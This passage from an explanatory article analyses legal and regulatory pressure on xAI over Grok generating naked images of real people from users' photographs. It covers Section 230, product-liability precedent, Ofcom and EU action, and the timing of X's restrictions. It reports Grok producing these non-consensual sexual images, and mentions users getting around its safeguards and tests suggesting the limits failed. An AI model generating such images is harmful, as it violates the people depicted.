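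A second possible defence is Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for information provided by somebody else. xAI could argue that the image is the user's content because the user provides the photograph and the instruction. But a company loses the protection for content it helped to create, even in part, and Grok generated the naked body, which is the part that caused the harm. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces, although courts don't have to follow his reading.

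X has a better claim to Section 230 immunity for a fake that someone made elsewhere and uploaded to its site. Section 230 is also a weak defense against the states' claims about misleading promises, because the company made those promises itself. The law does not apply to Asato's case in England.

Courts have some precedent for treating a chatbot as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot. St. Clair and the Tennessee teenagers can cite the ruling, but it came at an early stage and the parties later settled, so it doesn't bind the courts hearing their cases.

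### What changed Grok quickly

X limited Grok's public image feature to paying users before Indonesia announced the first block, so the blocks can't explain that change. By then Ofcom had contacted X, French ministers had reported the matter to prosecutors, and newspapers around the world were covering the images. X introduced the stricter limit on undressing real people on 14 January, the same day California announced its investigation. By that point two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its case. No one outside the company can say which of these events most influenced its decisions.

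Ofcom's dealings with X over pornography provide the clearest evidence of a regulator changing the product. Ofcom described a specific fault, and X corrected it without a fine or a formal finding. That fault was narrow and probably easy to fix, whereas stopping Grok from sexualising photographs meant restricting a feature that was drawing record numbers of people to X.

The European Commission can order temporary measures in urgent cases before it reaches a decision, but it doesn't appear to have done so over Grok. It may have thought the January restrictions made an order unnecessary, although Reuters' tests later that month suggest they didn't. Vergnolle points out that European regulators also face heavy pressure from the US government to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. This pressure gives them a reason to avoid any step that a court might overturn.

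Although the cases are slow, they allow investigators and opposing lawyers to demand internal records and question witnesses under oath, which a five-day block does not. Internal documents reported by the Washington Post suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If a court confirmed this, the company would find it much harder to blame the images on users who got around its safeguards.
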